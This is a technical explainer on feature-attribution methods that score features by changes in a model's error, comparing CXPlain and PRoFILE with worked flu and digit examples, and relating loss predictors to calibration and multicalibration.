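# Feature importance explanations from error predictors: fidelity, deletion tests and distribution shift

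## What does it mean to explain a prediction through the model's error?

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input to a machine-learning model mattered to a single prediction. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of an email or the entries in a patient's record. Researchers compute attributions because many of the most accurate models, especially neural networks, have too many internal parts for anyone to find the reasons for an output by inspecting them.

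Many attribution methods measure how the model's output changes when features are removed. Others measure how its error changes, and count a feature as important if the error rises without it. Measuring error requires the correct answer, which is usually unavailable once a model is in real use, so some of these methods train a second model to make estimates without it. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains one to estimate how much each feature reduces the error. PRoFILE, introduced in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020), trains one to estimate the error itself.

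### Predictor, loss and masking

The predictor is the model whose outputs need explaining, such as a classifier that receives a picture of a handwritten digit and returns the probability that it is an 8 and not a 3. An 8 is roughly a 3 with its left side closed, so erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8 should move the predictor's answer towards 3. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set this erasing task using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, repeated it on 20 images. Schwab and Karlen later built a classifier only for telling 8s from 3s, with an accuracy of 99.85%.

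A loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictor's output is on one input, given the true answer. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct class. If the picture shows an 8 and the predictor gives "8" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The loss is zero when the correct class gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

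Most predictors need a value for every input, so masking overwrites a feature with a replacement value instead of leaving it out. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists many replacements used across 26 explanation methods, including zeros, grey pixels, a blur, random draws from the data and the output of an image generator. Some replacements hide more than others; a blur, for example, leaves large smooth shapes such as mountains visible.

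For MNIST, zero is a natural replacement value because it is the background colour. But replacing a background pixel with zero changes nothing, so the empty left side of a 3 always gets an importance score of zero, even though that empty space distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an even simpler example, a predictor that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With replacement values of 0 and 0, an attribution that divides the change in output between the inputs gives each one half. With replacement values of 1 and 0, the second input is assigned the whole change because the first stays the same. Both attributions are correct for their respective comparisons, but a reader needs to know the replacement values to interpret either.

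### Output change and error change

Suppose the predictor gives a whole picture a 0.9 probability of being an 8, and 0.3 with the left-hand strokes masked. The arithmetic is the same for any two-class predictor.

| | Probability of 8 | Loss if the digit is an 8 | Loss if the digit is a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Left strokes masked | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| Change | −0.60 | +1.099 | −1.946 |

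Masking the strokes lowers the output by 0.6 whichever digit the writer meant, but the change in error depends on the true digit. If the digit is an 8, masking raises the loss by 1.099, so the strokes were making the prediction more accurate. If it is a 3 with a stray flourish on the left, masking lowers the loss by 1.946, because the strokes were pushing the prediction toward the wrong digit.

With only two classes, ranking features by output change and by error change gives the same order when the prediction is right and opposite orders when it is wrong. An error-based score therefore adds the most to an output-based score when the predictor is wrong, which is also when someone debugging it would want help.

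Covert and colleagues describe every method in their catalogue by how it removes features, which quantity it measures and how it summarises the result. By these criteria, CXPlain is very similar to occlusion, a much older method. Both set features to zero one at a time (or one patch at a time), but CXPlain measures the loss instead of the prediction.

That difference creates the need for a label, meaning the true answer for the input. Labels are available during development, and Schwab and Karlen point out that a second model is then unnecessary, because one can mask each feature, compute the loss with and without the mask, and subtract. When a classifier is sorting mail, no label is available, because the digit the sender wrote is what the classifier has to predict.

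When the true label isn't available, one option is to treat the predictor's own output on the full input as the truth. L2X, a method for selecting informative features, does something close to this, but the result measures departure from the original output, whether or not that output was correct, so it is again a kind of output change. The alternative is to collect past examples that have labels, compute the predictor's losses on them, and train an error predictor to estimate those losses from the input alone. Explaining a new prediction then requires no label, but the user depends on two models, either of which can be wrong.

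### The methods that serve as comparisons

Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. Some, such as Integrated Gradients, add up these rates along a path from a reference input to the real one. Gradient methods are quick, but they need access to the model's internals.

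*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random parts hidden and runs the predictor on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to copies close to the original, and uses its coefficients as the feature scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. DeepSHAP approximates this for neural networks by passing contributions backwards through the layers, which is far faster than running the predictor on thousands of masked copies.

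Removing features one at a time can give very different attributions from averaging over the orders in which they are added. Lundberg and Lee used a toy sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both, removing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion assigns each symptom −3. The Shapley calculation assigns each +1, the average of +5 when the symptom is added first and −3 when it is added second.

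Removing features one at a time has another weakness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call saturation. If either of two strokes is enough for the predictor to classify a digit as an 8, masking one of them does not change the output, and the gradient may also be zero. Both strokes then look irrelevant. Measuring the change in error instead of the change in output does not fix this, because the loss stays the same when the output does.

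### Fidelity, plausibility and causes in the world

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the predictor responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means the explanation should match the predictor's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. A feature that matters near one input may hardly matter across the whole dataset, and the reverse also happens.

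An attribution can look right to people and still be wrong about the predictor. For example, it might highlight the left-hand strokes of an 8 when the predictor is responding to the thickness of the pen line. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in grading fidelity, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

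An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show what the model had used.

They also name Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that fail to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to divide credit for outcomes such as the sickness score, and found that SHAP matched their answers better than LIME or DeepLIFT (the method of Shrikumar and colleagues) did. The criticism seems to me only partly fair, because the participants knew the rule they were explaining. But nobody knows a deep network in that way, so the match is little evidence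 of SHAP's fidelity on one.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise keeping true labels out of any test of fidelity, because labels bring in ideas about what the model should do, and a good method must explain wrong answers as well as right ones. The same reasoning applies to error-based scores. In the table above, changing the label from 8 to 3 reverses the sign of the left-hand strokes' score, even though the predictor stays the same. An error-based score therefore depends on the true label as well as the predictor. This suits someone looking for the source of a mistake, but it can mislead someone who only wants to know what drove the output.

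An explanation can also be faithful to a model without identifying causes in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Deleting "sneeze" from the record would lower the predicted probability of flu, but stopping the sneeze would not cure the patient, because the flu causes the sneeze. Schwab and Karlen call their training objective causal, but only in the sense that a feature causes an improvement in the predictor's performance, which does not establish causes outside the predictor.

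### When the data change

Every explanation simplifies the model, so any method will misrepresent it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured in degrees rather than as yes or no, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. Regions matter because the inputs a model receives in use often differ from its training data. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PRoFILE on several forms of this difference, which is called distribution shift.

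One kind of distribution shift is a change in the correlations between features. The experiments used artificial datasets with 10 to 50 features, then new data in which the correlation between features rose or fell by up to 0.2. Each feature kept the same average and spread, so checking the data one column at a time would not reveal the shift.

Image corruption is a distribution shift that is easy to see. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, and CIFAR-10-C contains versions of them with blur and other damage at increasing levels of severity. The objects are the same, but the pixels that identified them in the originals may no longer do so.

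The data can also come from a different source than the training data. Thiagarajan and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST and then gave it digits from USPS, a separate handwriting collection. Some of the USPS eights have shapes that are missing from MNIST, so the classifier has to extrapolate from its training data, even though a person still reads them as eights.

Distribution shift is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts shared this pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem,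 but the classifier would have little basis for classifying text from elsewhere.

Such a warning is only as reliable as the explanation is faithful to the model. A doctor who sees sneezing and headache listed as the reasons for a flu prediction may accept it because those symptoms fit medical knowledge. If the list is unfaithful, that fit is no evidence that the model reasoned soundly. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that in clinical decision support this can lead to incorrect treatment plans and harm to patients. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

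Distribution shift makes the doctor's job harder. At a new hospital, the predictor may be wrong more often, and the diagnoses that would reveal its mistakes may not arrive for weeks. An error predictor trained on the old hospital's patients may also be inaccurate for the new ones.

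## How do CXPlain and PRoFILE compute their scores?

CXPlain and PRoFILE both train a second model to compensate for the missing label. CXPlain's explanation model takes an input and returns an importance score for every feature. PRoFILE's error predictor, which Thiagarajan and colleagues call a loss estimator, returns one number for the whole input, so PRoFILE has to run it again for each masked feature.

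A flu model with three features is enough to work through both methods. Suppose a patient's record lists sneezing, headache and no fatigue. The patient does have flu, and the predictor gives flu a probability of 0.8. Masking each feature in turn gives these invented figures:

| | Probability of flu | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.80 | 0.223 | |
| Sneezing masked | 0.40 | 0.916 | +0.693 |
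| Headache masked | 0.60 | 0.511 | +0.288 |
| No fatigue masked | 0.90 | 0.105 | −0.118 |

Sneezing and headache helped the predictor, while the absence of fatigue pushed it away from the right answer.

### CXPlain's training targets

Schwab and Karlen start with a finished predictor and N labelled examples, each with p features. For every example, they run the predictor on the whole input and compute the loss, ε. They then mask feature i, run the predictor again and compute the new loss, ε₋ᵢ. The feature's raw score is the difference:

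Δεᵢ = ε₋ᵢ − ε

The last column of the table contains these differences. To put all examples on one scale, CXPlain divides each difference by their sum, which gives the feature's share, ωᵢ:

ωᵢ = Δεᵢ / (Δε₁ + Δε₂ + … + Δεₚ)

The shares for one example always add up to 1, so they don't show how much the features mattered in total. An example whose differences add up to 5 can have the same shares as one whose differences add up to 0.05. The formula also fails when every difference is zero, which saturation can cause if two features are interchangeable and no other feature matters.

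Each example takes p + 1 predictor calls, one for the whole input and one for each masked version, so the training set takes N(p + 1). Masking a 224 × 224 photograph one pixel at a time would take 50,177 calls, and masking a single pixel rarely changes the output much. Schwab and Karlen therefore masked blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which left 196 features and 197 calls per photograph. For short text messages, they deleted one word at a time.

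*Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen, 2018) introduced both formulas. Its predictor was a network with a separate subnetwork, or expert, for each feature, and Schwab and colleagues trained additional predictors, each without one of the experts. CXPlain drops that architecture and masks the inputs of an existing predictor, so it can explain any kind of model, including the random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) that Schwab and Karlen used for text messages. The drawback is that the existing predictor was never trained to predict without the masked feature.

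Schwab and colleagues also compared their objective with Shapley values. They describe the computation for Shapley values as factorial in the number of features, while theirs grows only linearly. This difference comes from removing features one at a time, not from measuring error instead of output, as they say. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, an earlier version of their catalogue, list a method called LossSHAP that also measures error but still has to consider combinations of features because it computes Shapley values.

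### When a difference is negative

For the flu patient, the three differences add up to 0.863, and the shares are 0.80 for sneezing, 0.33 for headache and −0.14 for no fatigue. Schwab and Karlen state that shares lie between 0 and 1, but this holds only if no difference is negative. They give no rule for negative differences, and neither do Schwab and colleagues when they set out the original objective.

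The problem is worse when the predictor is wrong. Suppose a second patient has the same record but does not have flu. The predictor's loss on the whole record is now 1.609. Masking sneezing changes it by −1.099, masking headache by −0.693 and masking no fatigue by +0.693. The sum is −1.099, and dividing by a negative number reverses every sign. An implementation could avoid this by setting negative differences to zero before dividing, or by using absolute values, but the three rules give very different shares:

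| Rule | Sneezing | Headache | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum, as in the formula | 1.00 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Set negative differences to zero first | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use absolute values | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The printed formula gives the highest share to the symptom that misled the predictor most. Setting negative values to zero hides both misleading symptoms. Taking absolute values keeps them, but a reader can no longer tell which features helped and which hurt. The choice therefore matters most for wrong predictions.

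In their experiments, Schwab and Karlen take absolute values to put the scores of different explanation methods on the same scale. They do this after each method has produced its scores, so it doesn't settle how to compute CXPlain's training targets.

### Training the explanation model

The explanation model receives only the input, X. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. CXPlain's scores therefore cannot show that a feature made a prediction worse, however an implementation handles negative differences.

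Training adjusts the model so that its shares, âᵢ, come close to the targets, ωᵢ. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

KL = ω₁ ln(ω₁/â₁) + ω₂ ln(ω₂/â₂) + … + ωₚ ln(ωₚ/âₚ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match. It is also undefined for a negative target, because a negative number has no real logarithm. If an implementation sets negative differences to zero, the targets for the patient with flu are 0.707, 0.293 and 0. An explanation model that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then has a divergence of 0.109. The training objective is the average divergence over all N examples.

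A feature with a target of zero adds nothing to the sum directly, so giving it a share raises the divergence only because the other features get less. If a model puts 10% of its total on irrelevant regions of an image and divides the rest correctly, the divergence is only 0.105. That penalty doesn't look especially strong, though Schwab and Karlen suggest that their objective strongly penalises scores outside the important regions, and that this may explain why CXPlain's image explanations looked more focused than those of other methods.

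Schwab and Karlen used two kinds of neural network as explanation models, a plain multilayer network and a U-net, which was designed to label every pixel of an image. Either one explains a new input in a single pass, without running the predictor. So if a hospital updates its flu model but keeps the old explanation model, the explanations will stay the same, even if the new flu model works differently.

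Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, note that one could in principle do this with any attribution method by computing many explanations in advance and training a model to reproduce them. For Shapley values, computing those explanations would take too much computation, so they designed a training objective that doesn't need them. They also timed CXPlain. Training took 538 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 93 minutes on Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection. Explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes, or a little over two seconds.

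### Uncertainty from repeated training

A single explanation model doesn't show how reliable its scores are, so Schwab and Karlen train M of them, each on its own bootstrap sample of N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N training examples. A feature's final score is the median of its M scores, and its uncertainty is the spread between a low and a high percentile of those scores, such as the 5th and the 95th.

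Suppose five models give sneezing shares of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.80. The median is 0.70, and with so few models the interval covers nearly the whole range from 0.62 to 0.80. Schwab and Karlen tried ensembles of 5 to 100 models. The targets depend only on the predictor, the example and the masking, so they need to be computed only once. The extra computation comes from training the additional models.

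The interval measures how much the scores vary with the choice of training examples and with randomness in training. It does not cover mistakes that all M models share. If zero is a bad replacement value for some feature, every model learns from the same misleading targets, so the interval may be narrow around a wrong score.

### Granger's definition of a cause

Both methods take their idea of causation from the economist Clive Granger. In his 1969 definition, one variable causes another if we can predict the second better with all available information than with everything except the first. This assumes that the available information includes every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect.

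Economists generally can't verify these assumptions from observations alone. Schwab and Karlen argue that both hold for a predictor, because its inputs come before its output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else influences that output. The argument is sound, but it shows only that masking sneezing caused the change in the predictor's output, given a particular replacement value. Covert and colleagues note that CXPlain is causal only in the same sense as other removal methods, which would include simple occlusion.

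The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes CXPlain's score as the extent to which a feature "causally contributed" to the predictor's output, measured as the decrease in error. Contribution to the output and decrease in error are different quantities, because the same change in output can raise or lower the error.

Thiagarajan and colleagues state the assumptions in a form that is harder to defend. They assume that the input contains all the variables needed to predict the target and comes before the target in time. The second condition fails for the flu model, because a patient catches flu before starting to sneeze. PRoFILE can still compute scores in such cases, but Granger's definition, as Thiagarajan and colleagues apply it, no longer justifies calling those scores causal.

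### PRoFILE's loss estimator

Thiagarajan and colleagues use the name PRoFILE for "Producing Robust Feature Importances using Loss Estimates". The loss estimator is a small network attached to the predictor, which must itself be a neural network. The predictor processes an input through a series of hidden layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The estimator takes the lists from several of these layers, puts each through its own small layer, joins the results and combines them into a single estimate, ŝ, of the predictor's loss.

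These small layers had 16 units each for non-image datasets and 128 each for CIFAR-10. The estimator is therefore much simpler than the U-net that CXPlain uses for images, but it starts from features that the predictor has already computed.

The two networks train together. At each step, comparing the predictor's output with the true label gives the actual loss, s, and a second objective measures how well ŝ agrees with s. Both objectives update the predictor, so training the estimator also changes the model it will help to explain. *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on skin-lesion images, added the estimator's objective to the predictor's ordinary loss with a weight of one half.

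PRoFILE offers two options for the second objective, pairwise ranking and dropout calibration. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tried the more obvious squared difference between ŝ and s, but the estimator ended up giving roughly the average loss for every image.

### Learning to rank losses

The ranking objective comes from active learning, where a developer with a limited budget chooses which unlabelled examples to pay people to label. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) attached a loss prediction module to a network and selected the examples with the highest predicted losses for labelling. Their tests began with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 in each round.

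They too had tried squared error, and it failed. A network's losses shrink as it trains, so the module mostly followed this general decline instead of learning which examples were harder. Only the order of the losses matters for choosing examples. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) later treated the whole problem as ranking and compared entire lists of examples.

Yoo and Kweon compare two at a time. They split each training batch into pairs and penalise the module when it puts a pair in the wrong order, or in the right order with too small a gap. For examples i and j, the penalty is:

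max(0, −I × (ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ) + γ)

The indicator, I, is 1 if example i has the higher true loss and −1 otherwise. The margin, γ, is the minimum gap between the estimates for the penalty to be zero. Yoo and Kweon set it to 1.

Suppose patient i has a true loss of 1.5 and patient j a true loss of 0.2, but the estimates are 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates are in the wrong order, and the penalty is the 0.3 difference between them plus 1, or 1.3. Training raises the first estimate and lowers the second until the first is larger by at least 1. Adding 100 to both estimates would leave the penalty unchanged, because it depends only on their difference.

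Thiagarajan and colleagues use the same formula for PRoFILE but print the indicator I as 1 or 0. If the pair above appears in the opposite order, with the lower-loss patient first, I is 0 and the estimates drop out of the formula. The penalty then equals γ whatever the estimates are, so its gradient, which determines how training changes each estimate, is zero and the estimator learns nothing from that pair. If I is −1 instead, the penalty is again 1.3 and the gradient corrects both estimates.

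How much this matters depends on how the program forms its pairs. If every pair appears in both orders, one of the two always has an indicator of 1, so the zeros do no harm. If each pair appears once, in random order, about half the pairs contribute nothing. The rest still push the estimates in the right direction, so the estimator would learn more slowly but would not learn the wrong order. Narayanaswamy and colleagues, who include three of PRoFILE's developers, give the indicator as 1 or −1, as do Yoo and Kweon, so the 0 may be a misprint.

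The margin could be important, although Thiagarajan and colleagues call it optional. Without it, an estimator that returns the same number for every input has a penalty of zero on every pair. A positive margin rules out this useless solution.

### Dropout calibration

PRoFILE's other objective uses Monte Carlo dropout, a way to measure a network's uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the same input several times and measures how much the outputs vary.

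Thiagarajan and colleagues run each training example T times. The label is known, so every run gives a loss, and these losses have a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The estimator receives the hidden-layer numbers averaged over the T runs, and its estimate should fall between μ − σ and μ + σ. The penalty is:

max(0, ŝ − (μ + σ) + ξ) + max(0, (μ − σ) − ŝ + ξ)

The optional margin, ξ, keeps estimates away from the ends of the interval. If four runs give losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.16 and the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56. With no margin, an estimate of 0.5 has no penalty and an estimate of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.14. When the losses vary more between runs, the interval is wider, so a wider range of estimates has no penalty.

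Schwab and Karlen mention Monte Carlo dropout as a way to estimate the uncertainty of CXPlain's importance scores with less computation than an ensemble, since it doesn't require training many models, but they warn that its estimates may be worse. PRoFILE uses Monte Carlo dropout only to train the loss estimator and does not attach an interval to each feature's score.

### From estimated losses to importance

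After training, PRoFILE uses the same subtraction as CXPlain, but with estimated losses instead of measured ones. A feature's importance is the estimated loss with that feature masked minus the estimated loss for the whole input. The score therefore measures how masking changes the estimate, which may differ from how it changes the predictor's actual loss.

For the flu patient, a ranking-trained estimator might give these values:

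| | Estimated loss | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 2.0 | |
| Sneezing masked | 5.5 | +3.5 |
| Headache masked | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| No fatigue masked | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The estimates are far from the true losses of 0.223, 0.916, 0.511 and 0.105, but they are in the right order. Sneezing therefore ranks first, headache second and no fatigue last. PRoFILE would give the same scores for the patient with the same record but no flu, although the true ranking for that patient is the reverse. CXPlain's explanation model would also give both patients the same scores, because it does not receive the diagnosis either.

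The estimate for the whole record cannot affect the ranking, because every feature's score subtracts the same 2.0. Sorting the features by their masked estimates of 5.5, 3.1 and 1.2 gives the same order. The subtraction does determine each score's sign, which shows whether masking the feature is estimated to make the prediction worse or better. In CXPlain, the subtraction also affects the shares. Without it, dividing the masked losses by their own sum would lower sneezing's share from 0.80 to 0.60.

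The sizes of ranking-trained scores have no fixed meaning. Suppose one estimator gives a first patient 0 for the whole record and 1 with sneezing masked, and gives a second patient 5 and 7. Sneezing then scores 1 for the first patient and 2 for the second. Another estimator might give the first patient 0 and 4, and the second 5 and 6. Both estimators put the four inputs in the same order, with gaps of at least 1, so neither would incur a penalty on any pair. With the second estimator, however, sneezing scores 4 for the first patient and 1 for the second.

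A doctor therefore shouldn't use such scores to decide which patient's prediction depended more on sneezing, or to conclude that sneezing mattered three times as much as headache for one patient. Dropout calibration avoids this problem in principle, because it trains the estimator to output values on the scale of the actual loss. Scores from different inputs can then be compared to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

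### What each method requires

| | CXPlain | PRoFILE |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | For training only | For training only |
| Access to the predictor | Outputs only | Hidden layers and the training process |
| Work before the first explanation | N(p + 1) predictor calls, then training the explanation model | Training predictor and estimator together |
| Work for each explanation | One pass through the explanation model | About p passes through predictor and estimator |
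| New replacement value | New targets and retraining | No retraining |

The choice between CXPlain and PRoFILE will often depend on access to the predictor. A hospital that buys a finished flu model can use CXPlain if it has labelled records and can run the model on them. It can't use PRoFILE as published, because its estimator has to be trained along with the predictor. Someone building a new neural network can use either.

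Thiagarajan and colleagues describe PRoFILE as only marginally more demanding than CXPlain at explanation time, since a computer can process the masked copies in parallel, but the total computation is still much greater. With 196 image blocks, PRoFILE needs 196 passes, or 197 including the whole image. Each pass runs both the predictor and the estimator, because the estimator needs the predictor's hidden layers.

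However, computing CXPlain's targets takes about as many predictor runs as explaining every training example once with PRoFILE. If all passes take the same compute, CXPlain uses less compute overall only after its users have explained more new inputs than there were training examples. Including the training of the explanation model raises that number further. The comparison with LIME and SHAP favours CXPlain much more. Schwab and Karlen gave each of those methods 10,000 altered copies per image, enough predictor calls to compute CXPlain's targets for about 50 images.

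Changing the replacement value from zero to the mean invalidates CXPlain's targets. The losses on whole inputs are still valid, but the user has to rerun the other N × p predictor calls and retrain the explanation model. With PRoFILE, the user only has to mask the features differently and run the same estimator.

PRoFILE has this flexibility because its training doesn't involve masking. Its ranking objective compares different training examples, such as two patients, whereas an explanation compares copies of one patient's record that differ in a single overwritten feature. An estimator that ranks patients well might still rank those copies badly. CXPlain's model does learn from the measured effects of masking, but only for the replacement value used in training.

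## What can an error predictor know, and when do its scores mislead?

An error predictor has to estimate a loss without seeing the true label, which the loss depends on. For the flu patient's record, with a predicted flu probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.223 if the patient has flu and 1.609 if not. A model that reads only the record cannot match both losses, so the best it can do is estimate the average loss for everyone with that record.

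The predictor's own output implies a value for this average. If 80% of such patients have flu, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the self-entropy estimate. When the loss is cross-entropy, this estimate equals the Shannon entropy of the predicted probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. With two classes, entropy peaks at 0.693 when both classes have probability 0.5, and falls to zero when either class is certain. Computing the estimate requires no labels or second model, so Gollakota and colleagues use it as the baseline an error predictor has to beat.

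### When a second model can do better

Suppose only 60% of patients with this record have flu. Their average loss is then 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 1.609, or 0.78, so the self-entropy estimate is too low by 0.28. The general formula is:

average loss = H(p) + (p* − p) × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

Here H(p) is the self-entropy estimate, p is the predicted probability of flu, p* is the actual frequency, ℓ₁ is the loss with flu and ℓ₀ is the loss without it. The formula holds for any proper loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error. A loss is proper if its average is lowest when the predicted probability is correct.

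If p equals p*, the correction is zero and self-entropy is the best possible estimate. The correction is also zero when ℓ₁ equals ℓ₀, which for cross-entropy happens at a predicted probability of 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot. A predictor that gives every patient 0.5 always has a loss of 0.693, so its self-entropy estimate is exactly right even if every patient has flu.

How many wrong probabilities an error predictor can find depends on what information it receives. Gollakota and colleagues define three levels:

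- A prediction-only loss predictor receives just the predicted probability.
- An input-aware one also receives the input features.
- A representation-aware one receives a further description of the input as well, such as the predictor's hidden-layer numbers, another model's features or an expert's notes.

PRoFILE's estimator uses the predictor's hidden layers, so it belongs at the last level. Access to these layers matters most for a small estimator, because a large enough one could compute similar features from the input.

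Suppose the flu model gives a probability of 0.8 to 100 young patients and 100 old ones, and 90 of the young and 70 of the old have flu. If an estimator of the model's log loss sees only the 0.8, its best estimate for every patient is 0.50, because 80% of the whole group have flu. An estimator that also sees age can estimate 0.36 for the young and 0.64 for the old, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.307 to 0.288. Gollakota and colleagues call this difference of 0.019 the loss predictor's advantage.

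Even this ideal use of age removes only about 6% of the squared error. The rest comes from not knowing which individual patients have flu.

### The link to multicalibration

The flu model in the age example is calibrated, because 80% of the patients it gives a probability of 0.8 have flu. It is not multicalibrated, which would also require its probabilities to match the observed frequencies within subgroups such as the young and the old. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an error predictor can beat the self-entropy estimate only if the model whose errors it predicts is not multicalibrated. They also prove that any multicalibration failure outside the blind spot makes it possible for an error predictor to beat that estimate.

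In the theorem, the size of a failure is a weighted average, over inputs, of the difference between outcome and predicted probability. The largest failure is at least half the best advantage and at most about its square root. If the best advantage is 0.02, for example, the largest failure is between 0.01 and about 0.14. Gollakota and colleagues prove this for two classes and for losses between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so applying the theorem to it requires restrictions on the predicted probabilities.

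The weights come from the error predictor and are largest where its estimate differs most from self-entropy, so a developer can look there for wrong probabilities. A developer who already knows that the model overestimates flu in old patients can build a better error predictor by adding a correction for those patients to the self-entropy estimate.

Gollakota and colleagues tested six families of predictor and four kinds of loss predictor on tabular datasets about credit default and bank marketing, and the results fit the theorem. The loss predictors' advantage rose with the predictor's multicalibration error and was larger in subgroups with worse calibration. It was negligible for well-calibrated predictors.

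Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, apply the theorem to classifiers that can decline to answer. Such a classifier should answer the inputs it is most likely to get right, so it has to rank them well. They argue that if no error predictor improves much on the classifier's own confidence, the ranking must already be nearly ideal. They say bad ranking lowers accuracy by at most the square root of twice the best advantage, whatever share of inputs the classifier answers. But their proof omits a division by that share. Restoring it makes the limit ten times looser for a classifier that answers one input in ten.

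Rabanser and Papernot's experiments still support the general idea. They trained image classifiers, then fitted error predictors to the classifiers' last hidden layer using held-out training images. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed as the classifiers trained. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and StanfordCars (196 classes), it grew substantially for ordinary classifiers. Temperature scaling, which rescales a classifier's outputs to improve its overall calibration, did not prevent this growth, but averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks did. The plots show the change in advantage since the first pass through the training data, so the flat line for CIFAR-10 could reflect a constant advantage rather than none.

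### Networks with a loss estimator attached

PRoFILE's predictor and estimator form what Gollakota and colleagues call a two-headed network, in which one head outputs the prediction and the other estimates its loss. For a classifier, the theorem implies that either the loss head adds little to the self-entropy estimate, or the prediction head gives wrong probabilities that the loss head could help to correct. A developer would want the loss head to add little by the end of training.

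The loss head may still be useful while the predictor is being improved, because it can reveal groups of inputs on which the predictor does badly. Gollakota and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The second network helps the first to improve, but training has gone well if the second can no longer tell the produced images from real ones.

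An error predictor can contribute more when it has information that the predictor lacked. For example, a hospital might use an X-ray model trained elsewhere and also have its patients' medical histories. PRoFILE's estimator has no such extra information, since its inputs all come from inside the predictor. It also learns from losses on the predictor's own training examples, which a large network can fit almost perfectly. Those losses may reveal little about the predictor's mistakes on new inputs, which is a good reason to hold data back, as Rabanser and Papernot did.

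The comparison with self-entropy does not apply to every task. A predictor that returns only a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, gives no probabilities from which to compute an entropy, so a loss estimator may be the only available guide to the predictor's error.

### From estimated loss to entropy

Gollakota and colleagues do not discuss feature importance, so this argument is an inference from their theorem. PRoFILE scores a feature by subtracting one estimated loss from another. If the predictor is well calibrated and the estimator is accurate, each estimate is close to the corresponding self-entropy estimate. The score is then close to the change in the entropy of the predictor's output, which anyone who can run the predictor can compute without an estimator.

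PRoFILE's ranking objective leads to much the same order as accurate loss estimates would, although it does not aim for accurate values. When a calibrated two-class predictor is more confident on one input than on another, the more confident prediction has the higher loss only if it is wrong, which happens less than half the time. Training on many such pairs therefore pushes the loss estimate for the more confident prediction below the other estimate, which matches the order of the predictions' entropies.

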